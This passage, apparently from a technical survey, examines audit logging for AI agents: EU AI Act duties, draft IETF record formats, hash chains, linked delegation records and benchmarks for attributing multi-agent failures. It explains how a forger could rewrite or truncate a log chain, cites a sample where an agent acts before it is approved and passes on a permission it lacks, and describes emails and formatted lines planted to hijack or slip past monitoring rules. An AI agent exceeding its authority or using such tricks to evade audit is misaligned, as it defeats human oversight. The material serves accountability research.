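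The Act requires documentation to be kept for ten years, so three years after a rejection an auditor could probably still read how the product was meant to score applicants, but might find no record of how it scored the rejected applicant. A sensible compromise would be to keep a short record of each decision for several years, with the score, the agent versions and the recruiter's approval, and to delete the bulky inputs sooner.

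### Do the logs have to be unaltered?

Article 12 does not mention tampering or require signatures or hash chains. It arguably implies some protection, since a log that anyone could rewrite would hardly provide the traceability the article demands, and a duty to keep logs makes little sense if the company may edit them. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their behaviour, but it does not list logs among the things to protect. An auditor may also be more worried about the vendor's own staff or agents than about third parties.

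The Act punishes companies that give authorities incorrect or misleading information, so submitting an altered log could lead to a fine. But the authority would first have to notice the change, and it may be unable to without tamper-evident records. The Act therefore seems to imply that logs must be unaltered, but not to require proof. A vendor could comply with the wording of Article 12 at level 0 of the "Auditable Agents" scale, with nothing protecting its records. The final standards may be stricter.

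### Personal data in the logs

A log of the recruitment agents' inputs would contain CVs, with names, employment histories and perhaps a gap explained by illness. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to hold only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes both principles in its checks on deletion policies.

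The AI Act leaves the GDPR intact, and its six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless data-protection law provides otherwise. The GDPR allows a company to process data when the law requires it to, and limits the right to erasure in the same situation. So the retailer can probably keep the required log entries for six months even if an applicant asks it to delete them. To keep data longer, it would need a separate justification, such as a likely legal claim, and this would be easier to establish for a short record of the decision than for the whole CV.

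The limit on what log entries may contain is less clear. Article 12 doesn't give the retailer a list of fields, so it can't show that the law required each one, as a bank with a statutory list can. If it logs every CV in full, a data-protection authority may object that it could have logged less. If it logs only the scores, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the scoring agent misread a qualification. The retailer could store each CV separately and put only a reference and a fingerprint in the log. It could then delete the CV without changing the log entry, although the fingerprint may count as personal data if somebody can still link it to the applicant.

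Bias testing creates a sharper conflict. To check whether the product disadvantages an ethnic group, the vendor may need data on applicants' ethnicity. The Omnibus allows this in exceptional cases, provided the vendor deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. The vendor must record why it needed the data, but a later auditor could not repeat the test on the same applicants. The rule protects people whose data could be misused to harm them, but it also makes the auditor rely more on the vendor's account of the results.

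### Should the Act have listed the fields?

The case for leaving the fields open is that no single list would suit every high-risk system. The list for biometric identification suits a search through a database of faces, but a recruitment log with the same fields would record when the system ran and who verified the result, but not why it gave an applicant a low score. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the Act prescribes outcomes, such as traceability and oversight, rather than technical designs. A list written for the systems of 2024 might well have omitted delegation between agents, and amending a law is slow. Standards bodies can revise a technical document more easily, although these two standards have also been slow.

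One objection to Article 12 is that a company can satisfy its wording and still keep records that an investigator can't use to answer any of their questions. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are insufficient for high-risk work shared between people and AI. It contends that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody properly exercised, and proposes a minimum trace of interactions between people and AI. The paper describes these failures well, but its claim that ordinary logs fail to conform goes further than Article 12, which does not mention delegation.

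*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) makes the argument more carefully, using Article 14, which requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system. Suppose the log shows that a recruiter approved a shortlist at 10:32. If it does not link her approval to the ranking she saw, or show whether she could open the CVs behind that ranking, the log cannot establish that effective oversight was possible. The vendor may have met part of its logging duty and still have no evidence on the disputed point. This is the missing-field problem from "Auditable Agents" in a legal setting.

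A short compulsory list for systems made of several agents would answer most of this objection without prescribing the whole format. It could require an identifier that stays with each task, the version of each agent's definition, the person or agent that made the request, and any human approval and what the approver saw. These fields would be as useful in a hospital as in a recruitment department, and they contain far less personal data than the inputs. The standards could still include them, but a vendor could then choose another method and argue that its logs were good enough.

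## Two draft internet standards for agent audit records

Article 12 leaves open what an agent's log should contain, and two proposals try to fill the gap. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies a format for a single agent's log. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes how users, agents and outside services could link the records they each keep. Both are individual drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and the IETF has not endorsed either.

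Both drafts are in their second version, numbered 01. Sharif's is dated 19 August 2026, and Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture is dated 7 September. Each expires after six months unless renewed. Sharif hopes his format will become a formal standard. Kühlewind and Birkholz intend theirs only as an informational document, and they list the standards that would still have to be written.

Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF for a session to form a working group on the subject. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, and the request's history gives no reason. The IETF does have some interest in agents, since three of the five such sessions at its July meeting concerned them (IETF, 2026). Rival drafts also exist, such as Sato's *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), so a company that adopts one of these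 formats today may have to change it later.

### The fields of an Agent Audit Trail record

Every record in Sharif's format must have twelve fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Record identifier | A unique code for this record |
| Time | When the event happened |
| Agent identifier | A lasting name for the agent |
| Agent version | The version of its software |
| Session identifier | A code for the run |
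| Action type | Tool call, tool response, decision, delegation, escalation, error or lifecycle event (such as a start or stop) |
| Action detail | Particulars, such as the name of the tool |
| Outcome | Success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated |
| Trust level | How thoroughly the agent's identity is verified, from L0 to L4 |
| Record phase | Whether the recorder wrote the entry before, during or after the action |
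| Parent identifier | The identifier of the previous record |
| Previous hash | The fingerprint of the previous record |

Sharif's March version had eleven required fields but no record phase. Developers who had built software on it pointed out that a log written after the event cannot show that a check stopped anything. The August version therefore requires the recorder to log a denial before the action would have run. High-risk systems must record the decision before any action that changes something outside the agent, and Sharif expects a second record with the result afterwards.

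The record phase is only the recorder's claim about when it wrote the record. In Sharif's own sample log, a call to a sanctions-screening tool is labelled as recorded before it ran, yet the record includes the call's duration, 145 milliseconds, which could be known only after the call finished. The time field gives the time of the event, so it doesn't show when the record was written. A signed timestamp from an outside authority would show that the record existed by a certain moment. Sharif makes this timestamp optional and estimates that it takes 50 to 200 milliseconds per record.

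No mandatory field records the agent's owner, the rules that applied to it or the person who approved it. Sharif recommends that the first record of a session include a fingerprint of the agent's configuration. If the configuration includes the instructions, the fingerprint would help an auditor find out whether the refund agent had loaded version 3 or version 4.

The format also bans raw inputs and outputs from the log. A record of the disclosed email would show that the agent called the mail tool and would include a fingerprint of the message, but not its text or recipient. If the company keeps the text in a separate system, the auditor can use the fingerprint to confirm that the text is the original. Without the text, the auditor lacks a field needed to decide whether the email broke the disclosure rule.

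Companies should not rely on the draft's tables of legal compliance because they contain errors. The draft gives August 2026 as the start of the AI Act's logging duties, although the Digital Omnibus, which changed that date, took effect three weeks before this version was published. It also presents the fields for remote biometric identification as if they applied to every high-risk system, and describes ISO/IEC 24970, the logging standard, as a standard on life cycle processes.

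### A three-record chain by hand

The recording software calculates the previous hash by writing the whole previous record in a standard form and running the result through SHA-256, a widely used fingerprint function. The standard form is necessary because the same content would otherwise produce a different fingerprint if its fields were in a different order.

Suppose the refund agent makes three records on the morning of 1 June. This example simplifies their contents and uses invented four-character fingerprints. Real fingerprints have 64 characters, because a forger could find a match for a four-character one by trying different wordings.

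| Record | Content | Previous hash in the record | Fingerprint of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:18, looks up order 5512 | none | 3f9a |
| 2 | 09:20, refunds $150 | 3f9a | b07c |
| 3 | 09:21, emails the customer | b07c | 61e2 |

The last column is not part of the log. The auditor calculates it from each record.

That evening an employee opens the log and changes $150 to $90, which would not have needed a supervisor's approval. The auditor then checks the chain:

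1. Record 1 still gives 3f9a, and record 2 contains 3f9a, so the link between them is intact.
2. Record 2 now gives d415, but record 3 contains b07c, so the link between them is broken.

From the broken link, the auditor can tell that somebody changed record 2, or the fingerprint in record 3, after the agent wrote them, but not what the original amount was or who made the change.

A more careful forger would also replace b07c in record 3 with d415. Record 3's fingerprint would then change from 61e2 to, say, 8c30. A fourth record containing 61e2 would expose the change, but there is no fourth record, so both checks pass. For the same reason, anyone can edit the newest record in a chain without breaking a link.

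### What an intact chain can hide

In a longer chain, the forger has to recalculate every later fingerprint. Putting a record into standard form and fingerprinting it takes about 0.11 milliseconds in Sharif's benchmarks, so the forger could rewrite 10,000 records in about a second. A chain therefore gives little protection against whoever controls the whole log.

Other faults don't require any recalculation:

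- The agent pays a second customer through a tool that writes nothing to the log. The three records still fit together.
- The agent records that a supervisor approved the refund when nobody did. The false entry becomes part of a valid chain.
- Somebody deletes record 3. Records 1 and 2 still fit together.

Sharif recommends ending each session's log with a closing record, so that an auditor can detect whether the last records were deleted. The closing record contains a fingerprint calculated from the whole session and should also give the number of records. He does not require one, because an agent that crashes cannot write it. After a crash, monitoring software should add a closing record that gives the crash as the reason. Someone who deletes the last ten records could therefore make the log look as if the agent had crashed.

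### Signatures, outside copies and public logs

A signature on each record stops anyone without the secret key from rewriting the chain. Sharif makes signatures optional, and his sample log of a £500 payment has none. His signing procedure uses the agent's own key, so an attacker who controls the agent might be able to sign false records.

For agents with a verified identity, Sharif recommends that a separate program, which could be a gateway that all the agent's calls pass through, write the records and sign them with its own key. He argues that such a program has no incentive to omit or alter anything. That is plausible if the concern is tampering by the agent, but less so if the company running it might tamper with the records. In his sample log, the payment agent and the gateway belong to the same fictional firm. *AGTP-LOG* (2026), another draft submitted to the IETF, gives the signing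 key to the platform that operates the log so that agents cannot forge their own records, but an auditor would still need to know who runs the platform.

Outside custody means someone other than the agent's operator holds a copy. Sharif suggests a second store, run by a compliance team or an outside auditor, that accepts new records but allows no changes to existing ones. Software would compare the two stores every hour or every day. The operator could instead deposit only the latest fingerprint, which takes less storage. If the shop had sent 61e2 to its accountants at 09:30, the forged chain ending in 8c30 would not have matched it. A deposit protects only the records made before it.

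A *transparency log* does this for many organisations at once. It is a shared list, often public. The operator can add entries, but nobody can change old ones without detection. Kühlewind and Birkholz want important records registered in such a log, whose operator returns a receipt for each one.

Many transparency logs arrange fingerprints in a tree. With four records, the operator combines the fingerprints of records 1 and 2 into a new fingerprint, does the same with 3 and 4, and combines the two results into a top fingerprint. To prove that record 3 is in the log, the operator supplies the fingerprint of record 4 and the combined fingerprint of 1 and 2. The auditor uses these and record 3 to calculate the top fingerprint, then compares it with the published one. A proof for a log of a million records needs only about 20 fingerprints. If the operator showed the shop and the auditor different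 lists, their top fingerprints would differ, and the shop and the auditor could discover this by comparing them. Where one operator might be compromised, Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend registering records in several logs.

Each measure detects different faults:

| Fault | Chain alone | Signatures, if the forger lacks the key | Fingerprints deposited outside | Another party's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
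| Event never logged | No | No | No | Yes, if it involved that party |
| False entry at the time | No | No | No | Sometimes |
| Ending deleted | No | No | Yes, up to the last deposit | Yes, for events that involved that party |
| Whole chain rewritten | No | Yes | Yes, up to the last deposit | Sometimes |

### Recording approvals as well as actions

The audit-trail design that Ojewale and colleagues published in January 2026 also uses a hash chain, but to record changes to a language model or its settings. Small programs attached to the training, deployment and operating software report each change. The reports go into a store that doesn't allow later edits, and auditors get tools to check and search it.

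People's decisions go into the same chain. An approval, a waiver of a normal control or a formal statement (for example, that an evaluation was complete) becomes a record naming the person responsible, with the reason, the scope and references to supporting documents. A program can then check these records against rules, such as that an approval must come before any completed deployment. Sharif's seven action types do not include the approval of a new version, although an optional field can show that a person overrode an agent. The shop would need something like Ojewale and colleagues' trail to show who approved version 4 on 28 May, and something like Sharif's to show the refund on 1 June.

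Ojewale and colleagues claim that an auditor can recalculate the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated it, but a chain passes this check even if its last records are missing or somebody has recalculated it throughout. The check would reveal a careless edit to the newest record, because each record also contains its own fingerprint. It can reveal truncation only if someone outside has the latest fingerprint or the number of records. The paper does mention outside timestamps and transparency services as ways to strengthen the store.

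The drafts also propose that a company that won't share its logs could publish a signed pointer to a record. The pointer gives the record's location and identifier and a few harmless details, such as a model's version and a file's fingerprint. A business customer's auditor could confirm that the supplier's record exists and matches the file without reading the rest of the record, but would still depend on the supplier for the content.

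Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source Python library to show that developers can add such a trail with few changes to their code. They have not yet tested whether it helps anyone conduct an audit, and they call for research on how developers, auditors and regulators use these records. They warn that a trail shows the order of events but does not prove that one event caused another.

### Linking the records of users, agents and services

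Sharif's format is weak at linking one agent's records to another's. Each agent keeps its own chain with its own clock, and a delegation record names the agent that received the task. If an agent splits into parallel runs, the delegation record must also point to the new session, but Sharif's list of delegation fields doesn't include one for this. Developers may add their own fields, so two companies could record the same link under different names.

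The architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz is mainly about linking records. The user's side, every agent and every outside service each keep their own records. With each request, the sender passes an *audit context*, which contains an identifier for the whole task, a reference to the event that led to the request, the name of the agent and the person it is acting for. The sender could put this context in the header of an ordinary web request. An auditor would later collect the records with the same task identifier and follow the references from one to the next. The method resembles the way share orders are linked in the United States, but has no central collector.

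The architecture has four types of record:

- *Interaction records* contain prompts, answers, instructions, approvals and refusals, including conversations between agents.
- *Action records* describe a call to a tool or service at the point where it took effect.
- *Delegation records* show who gave authority to whom, for what purpose and with what limits.
- *Authorization transition records* show each change in what an agent may do, such as a new permission, an approval, a revocation or an expiry.

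Kühlewind and Birkholz include sample records, but the field names are placeholders. They propose defining the exact formats later, so a developer could not yet build compatible software from the draft alone.

### Authority that changes during a task

An agent may start a task with permission to read a calendar, get the user's permission to change it, and lose both permissions an hour later. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore treat authority as changing over time. An auditor can read the authorization transition records in sequence and work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment.

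The draft's own samples show why this is useful, probably by accident. They share one task identifier, so an auditor would read them as parts of the same task:

- At 10:00 an agent creates a calendar event. The action record lists permission to write to the calendar.
- At 10:01 the agent gives a sub-agent permission to send email until 10:30.
- At 10:02 the user approves a change in the calendar permission from "read" to "read and write".

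According to these records, the agent changed the calendar two minutes before the user allowed it to. It also passed on permission to send email, though no record shows that it had that permission. The samples are presumably meant to illustrate the format rather than to describe one consistent task. But an auditor with only the action record would have found nothing wrong, because that record lists the permission as valid.

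### Why an agent's own record cannot settle a dispute

An agent's log can help its developers find a fault, but in a dispute it is a statement by an interested party. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore want tools and services to record each request as it arrived, rather than as the agent reported it, and want an independent auditing service to sign and store the records.

*Attestation* adds evidence about the software and settings that produced a record. Usually, a protected part of the computer takes a fingerprint of the running program and signs it with a key that the program cannot reach. A verifier compares the fingerprint with those of approved versions, and the record includes or refers to the result. If the fingerprint covered the refund agent's instructions, this could show which version the agent had loaded at 09:20, but not that the agent followed them. If the language model ran on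 another company's computers, evidence about the agent's own computer would not cover the model.

Attestation is optional in the architecture, and the weakest kind is a statement that the agent signs about itself. An auditor therefore has to check who vouches for a record before relying on it. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest that a missing attestation should itself be recorded. This seems sensible, because otherwise a company could switch attestation off during a period it wanted to hide, and the records would not show that it had done so.

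### The wrong plane ticket

Kühlewind and Birkholz illustrate the need for linked records with the example of a user who asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The user gets a non-cancellable business-class ticket and wants a refund, but cannot tell which of the three agents was at fault.

With invented details, the linked records might look like this:

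| Record | Kept by | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | The user's app | "Book me a cheap flight to Lisbon on Friday" |
| Delegation to the agency | The user's agent | One economy seat, up to $200 |
| Delegation to the airline | The agency's agent | One seat in any cabin, up to $900 |
| Action | The airline's booking system | Business class, non-cancellable, $840 |

The auditor compares each record with the one before it. An economy seat for up to $200 is a reasonable interpretation of "cheap", and the ticket fits the request the airline received. But the agency's agent was allowed to spend $200 on an economy seat, and it authorised the airline to sell a seat in any cabin for up to $900. The fault is therefore in the agency's delegation to the airline. A program could find this mismatch just by comparing the prices and cabins.

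If the records showed that the user's agent had asked the agency for any seat at any price, the fault would lie with the user's agent. If they showed that the agency had forwarded the request for an economy seat under $200, the auditor would look at the airline. An authorization transition record could also clear the agency, for example by showing that economy was full and the user pressed "approve" when the app offered a business-class seat for $840.

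The complaint about cancellation is harder to decide. The records show that the user did not ask for a cancellable ticket, and nobody in the chain was told to book one. Cheap tickets often can't be cancelled, and the records don't show whether a competent agent would have checked.

Suppose the agency claims that the user's agent asked for any cabin up to $900 and changed its log after the complaint. An intact hash chain in that log would not refute the claim, because the agent's operator could have recalculated the chain. The auditor needs the agency's record of the request it received. If the user's agent signed its requests, the agency should be able to produce a signed message that mentions $900. If the only signed message mentions $200, the agency's defence fails. Without signatures, a transparency receipt from before the complaint could at least show that the $200 version existed by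 then.

The user is in the weakest position. The architecture has the user's side keep its own record of what the user asked for, but most people would probably use an app from the company that provides the agent. If the agent caused the mistake, that company would also control the user's evidence. The user could ask for a signed copy of each instruction and approval, but few people are likely to keep one for a cheap flight.

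### Privacy, missing parties and lost context

Linking records to make mistakes easier to trace also makes people easier to trace. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that a shared task identifier lets others follow a user's activity from one service to the next. The audit context can also reveal who took part earlier in the task and roughly how large the task was. The airline could learn more about the user's arrangements than it needs to sell a ticket.

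They propose several remedies. A transparency log can hold a fingerprint of the conversation instead of its text, although the entry still reveals when an interaction took place. A company can encrypt the task identifier so that only the auditor can read it, or replace the list of earlier participants with a meaningless code before a request leaves its systems. The code protects the user, but only the company that created it can say what it stands for. An auditor who starts from the airline's records would then need the agency's cooperation to trace the request further back.

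Someone can also work out the data behind a fingerprint when there are few possible values. If the hidden value is one of 10,000 customer numbers, they can fingerprint all 10,000 and see which matches. Sharif writes that nobody can reverse a fingerprint to recover the original data, which is true of a long message but not of a customer number like this. Adding a secret random value before fingerprinting would prevent this guessing, though the company would have to keep that value for the auditor.

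Another problem is that deleting personal data breaks the chain. Sharif replaces the deleted record with a *tombstone*, which contains the reason for the deletion and the original record's fingerprint, so that checking software can accept the broken link. But the draft also requires the software to treat every broken link as tampering, so two programs could give different results for the same log.

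A tombstone also lets a dishonest company remove evidence. Someone with access to the log could replace the record of the $150 refund with a tombstone, using the fingerprint already in the next record, and cite data-protection law. The auditor would see that a record was missing, but not whether the reason was genuine. Requiring a data-protection officer to sign each tombstone would make this harder, but Sharif does not require it.

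Privacy measures cannot help when a company keeps no records. Kühlewind and Birkholz state that their architecture does not solve the problem of a hostile service that refuses to record what happened, or of operators who all collude. Securities regulators can require both sides of a transaction to report it, but these drafts rely on companies choosing to take part, and a company has a reason not to if it expects its records to be used against it.

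The architecture includes an option that would reduce this problem, in which two agents send each other copies of their records over their existing connection. If the airline loses its log, the agency still has a copy. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that this requires more trust in the agents' operators than an independent store would, because each operator runs its own store. But operators in a dispute usually have opposing interests, so their copies could be good evidence when they agree. An airline that sends no records gains nothing from the exchange, and the agency could refuse to deal with it if the agency can do without the airline's fares.

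Context can also get lost between two companies that both keep good records. The architecture relies on OAuth, a common standard for letting one program use another service on a person's behalf. Sweeney (2026), an engineer, asked on an IETF mailing list for guidance on chains in which one step instead uses cookies, fixed access keys or a company's own session codes. The September draft still has no rule for such steps.

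In the flight example, the agency's agent might log in to the airline's website with the agency's ordinary account. The airline would record a purchase by the agency, without the task identifier or any sign that the request began with the user. An auditor could probably still match the two companies' records by the passenger's name and the ticket number. But if the agent had made thousands of identical price searches for different customers, the auditor might not be able to tell from the airline's log which search was for which customer.

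## Finding the step that caused a failure: experiments on agent logs

An auditor with complete, linked records still has to work out what went wrong. *Failure attribution* means identifying which agent and which step caused a task to fail. In the plane ticket case, the auditor had only four records to compare, but the log of a single task can have more than a hundred steps.

The step where an error becomes visible is often not the step that caused it. A traditional program usually stops with an error message at the point of failure, but an agent can fail silently, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out. An early bad decision may have no visible effect until many steps later. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes an example from work by Bai and colleagues on agents that repair security flaws in software. When a repair passed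 its tests but left the code vulnerable, the mistake rarely began at the step where the agent edited the code.

### A wrong figure at step 2

Suppose an office uses three agents to reorder printer paper, with a spending limit of $2,000. The log reads as follows:

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coordinator | Asks how much paper the office used last month |
| 2 | Research agent | Opens the stock record and reports "400 boxes" |
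| 3 | Coordinator | Asks the buying agent to order the same amount |
| 4 | Buying agent | Finds paper at $30 a box |
| 5 | Buying agent | Calculates a total of $12,000 |
| 6 | Coordinator | Checks the order and approves it |
| 7 | Buying agent | Puts 400 boxes in the basket |
| 8 | Buying agent | Submits the payment |
| 9 | Buying agent | Reports that the payment service declined the order |

The stock record actually listed 400 reams. A box holds ten, so the office needed 40 boxes, which would have cost $1,200. The task failed at step 9, but the payment service was right to decline the order, and the buying agent's arithmetic was correct.

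The usual test for a *decisive error* is whether correcting the step would have made the task succeed. Step 9 fails the test because retrying the payment would only produce another refusal. Step 2 passes because, if the research agent had reported 40 boxes, the same later steps would have led to an order within the limit. Step 6 also passes, because the coordinator could have compared the order with the stock record and corrected the quantity. When several steps pass, researchers usually choose the earliest.

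### Who&When: the right step in one case out of seven

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) formally defines this test. Z(τ) is 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Correcting the action of agent i at step t produces a new run, τ^(i,t). The error is decisive if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0, and the definition attributes the failure to the earliest decisive error.

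They then built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed attempts by 127 agent systems to answer real-world questions. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, each for a particular question, and their logs have at most ten steps. The remaining system, Magentic-One, is a hand-built team of five agents, and its logs have 5 to 130 steps.

Three experts spent about 84 hours annotating the logs. Each took a third of them, named the responsible agent and the decisive step, and marked the answers they were unsure about (between 15% and 30%). They discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed, then checked one another's work. The labels are expert judgements about what correcting a step would have achieved, because the procedure did not include making the correction and running the system again.

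Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model to find the step:

- *All at once:* the model reads the whole log and names the step.
- *Step by step:* the model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- *Binary search:* the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step remains.

With GPT-4o, the step-by-step method was the best at finding the decisive step, but its accuracy averaged only 14.2%, compared with 11.6% for picking a step at random. The all-at-once method was the best at naming the responsible agent, at 53.5%, but it was worse than chance at finding the step, at 8.7%.

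The paper order example shows a weakness in each method. A model reading step by step reaches "400 boxes" before anything looks suspicious, so it may pass over the real error and stop later at something that merely looks wrong, such as the $12,000 total. A model that reads the whole log before answering has more evidence but must pick out one step among many, and language models often have trouble retrieving a detail from a long text. On the longest logs, all three methods scored close to zero.

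Telling the model the correct answer to the original question helped. On the algorithm-built systems, it raised step-by-step accuracy from 15.3% to 25.5%. An auditor may not know the correct answer, because a complaint often shows that a result was wrong but not what it should have been.

The scoring is also strict, because an answer that is one step off counts as wrong. On the Magentic-One logs, the all-at-once method came within five steps of the label in 43.1% of cases. An answer that close could save an engineer some reading in a log of 130 steps, but it would be nearly useless for the paper order. All three methods correctly identified which Magentic-One agent caused the most failures. A developer can use this to decide which agent to improve first, but it is little help in resolving a single customer's complaint.

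TRAIL, a benchmark that Deshpande and colleagues published in the same year, consists of agent traces in which people marked errors and sorted them into categories. A method therefore has to identify the kind of error as well as locate it, and the error need not be the one that decided the outcome. According to Shah and Kathrotia, even models designed for long texts performed poorly at locating the errors in TRAIL. Progress since then is easier to follow on Who&When, because the main 2026 methods described below have published results on that benchmark or its successors but not on TRAIL.

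### What raised the scores

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identified the decisive step in Who&When with 52.7% accuracy and the responsible agent with 72.3%. A language model first maps which steps used information or instructions from earlier ones. It then lists suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and what later steps did with it, and chooses the decisive step. For the paper order, the map would connect the $12,000 at step 5 to the quantity at step 3, and that quantity to the report at step 2.

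Newer language models account for part of the improvement. With GLM-5.2, the model used to get the 52.7% result, the old step-by-step method scored 27.2% and binary search scored 31.5%. The comparison with the original 14.2% is rough, because that average gives the set of long Magentic-One logs the same weight as the larger set of short logs, while Deng and colleagues pool all 184 logs. In 2025, stronger models did not reliably improve accuracy. On the Magentic-One logs, OpenAI's o1 raised step-by-step accuracy from 7.9% to 13.8%, but DeepSeek R1 lowered it to 6.9%.

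Tracing errors also seems to matter. When Deng and colleagues kept DeFA's list of suspicious steps but removed the links between errors and their effects, accuracy fell to 40.2%, below the 43.5% that the best competing method scored with the same model. The full method's list included the labelled step in 83.2% of cases, but in about three cases out of ten DeFA listed that step and then chose another. On logs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA's accuracy was only 17.2%.

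*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model's internal activity instead of its written judgement. They run the log through the model, save the numbers it computes internally at each step, and train a small network to rank the steps. The training data included 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs. ReCast beat the strongest method they compared it with by 5.65 percentage points on the algorithm-built systems and 9.19 points on Magentic-One. Deng and colleagues did not include ReCast in their comparison, so it is unclear whether it is more accurate than DeFA. For an audit, DeFA has the advantage that it gives an explanation a person can check, whereas ReCast gives a score for each step.

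Better records help whichever method is used to find the failure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that the Who&When logs contain the agents' outputs but not their inputs. They estimate that in at least 21% of the cases, a developer could not reliably identify the cause from such a log. In the paper order example, "400 boxes" looks like a good answer if the log omits the stock record.

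Chen and colleagues built a benchmark, TraceElephant, from records of 220 failures, including the agents' inputs, settings and tool results. An agent that could search these full records found the decisive step in 30% of cases, compared with 17% when it had only the outputs. The all-at-once method improved from 16% with the outputs alone to 28% with the full records.

Shah and Kathrotia report a far larger gain. They injected faults into 120 runs, for example by reusing an old approval after undoing part of the task. An ordinary log of tool calls was enough to find the exact step that caused the failure in 16.7% of these runs. Recording every transfer of information between an agent's prompt, history, memory and surroundings raised the figure to 98.3%. They designed both the faults and the records, so the experiment shows that the extra records can expose faults of these kinds, but natural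 failures in a live system are likely to be messier.

Results on Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, need the same caution. Each run contains one deliberately inserted error, so the labels are more certain than expert opinion. DeFA found the step with the error in 80.3% of a sample of 300 text logs, but the simple all-at-once method already found it in about 70%. An inserted error may also stand out more than one an agent made by itself.

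### Testing a cause by running the task again

Most of these methods still rely on a judgement about what would have happened. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that investigators should test a causal claim by restoring the system to a saved moment, changing only the suspected cause and letting the agents continue. In the paper order example, investigators would replace "400 boxes" with "40 boxes" in what the coordinator receives after step 2 and see whether the payment went through.

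One rerun is weak evidence, because the order might have succeeded on a second attempt without any correction. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore describes a tool that resamples a step and measures how the distribution of outcomes changes. So far, the tool has been validated only on artificial cases with known answers.

In TraceElephant, letting the investigating agent rerun the system raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. This gain is much smaller than the one from fuller records, perhaps because the agent has to suspect the right step before it can test it.

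Pakhomov and Nijkamp also found that a restored system may not behave like the original. They saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and used a fixed script in place of a language model. Copies restored from the same state always behaved the same way, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. They differed because the saved states didn't include the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined the failures. When this position was saved too, all 24 matched the original run.

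An investigator who only compared the copies with each other would have concluded that the replay was accurate. Comparing the task's final grades would not have helped either, because they were all the same. An investigator needs to check an unaltered replay against the original log before drawing conclusions from an altered one.

Replays also need substitutes for the outside world. An auditor can't send a real payment thirty times to see how often it fails, and a simulated payment service may respond differently from the real one. The auditor may also be unable to reproduce a language model's random sampling if the model runs on another company's servers.

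### Approvals and times missing from the logs

Finding a broken rule can be easier than finding a cause, provided the log contains the necessary fields. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) checked recorded runs from three security benchmarks with MonPoly, an existing program for checking rules about sequences of events. One rule required an earlier approval for any destructive action. Shah and Kathrotia mention, in describing this study, that the replayed logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps.

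| Benchmark | Runs or records | With an explicit approval | With real timestamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 6,899 | 0 | 0 |
| STAC | 483 | 6 | 0 |
| R-Judge | 571 | 2 | 0 |

The logs preserved the order of the tool calls, so the program could check that a payment came after a search. It could not check whether a person had approved the payment first, or whether an approval was less than 24 hours old. The rules that depended on approvals therefore failed the condition that "Auditable Agents" calls policy checkability. Because the AgentDojo logs contained no approvals, these rules flagged every risky kind of action, just as a list of risky tool names would have. They caught 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

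Some of the gaps come from how researchers designed the tests. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and never gets a chance to approve anything. STAC lets users reply, but Kekatos and colleagues found permission before the harmful step in only 3 of its 483 conversations, even when they searched the users' own words. They also examined 1,980 runs of τ-bench, a customer service simulation whose instructions require agents to get confirmation before changing a booking or an order. Users gave permission before a change in 52.5% of those runs.

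The finding therefore covers only these three benchmarks and is not a survey of company logs. Some research data does include timestamps, since Shah and Kathrotia list TRAIL among the formats that record them.

Kekatos and colleagues could write better rules when the logs held enough detail. In one example, two banking runs both read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. The first run pays a supplier listed in the past transactions, while the second sends money to an account number that appears only in an email planted by an attacker. A rule that flagged only unfamiliar payees reduced false alarms from 44% to 24%, but it also reduced the share of successful attacks detected from 79.2% to 70%.

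An attacker could defeat this rule in 94% of the flagged runs by planting a line formatted like an entry in the account data. Kekatos and colleagues prevented this by accepting a payee as familiar only if it appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had made. The log had accurately recorded the planted line as text that reached the agent, so an auditor can judge such an entry only by knowing its source. Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for each event, including the source, the time, the approval and the state of the system before and after.

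### LEDGER: from a claim back to its evidence

The methods above start from a known failure or a written rule. Often, though, a reviewer has only an agent's report and wants to know whether to believe it. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, present a tool that links each conclusion in the report to the actions and files behind it. It works in four stages:

1. A program runs beside the agent, copies its transcript and splits it into records without interpreting them.
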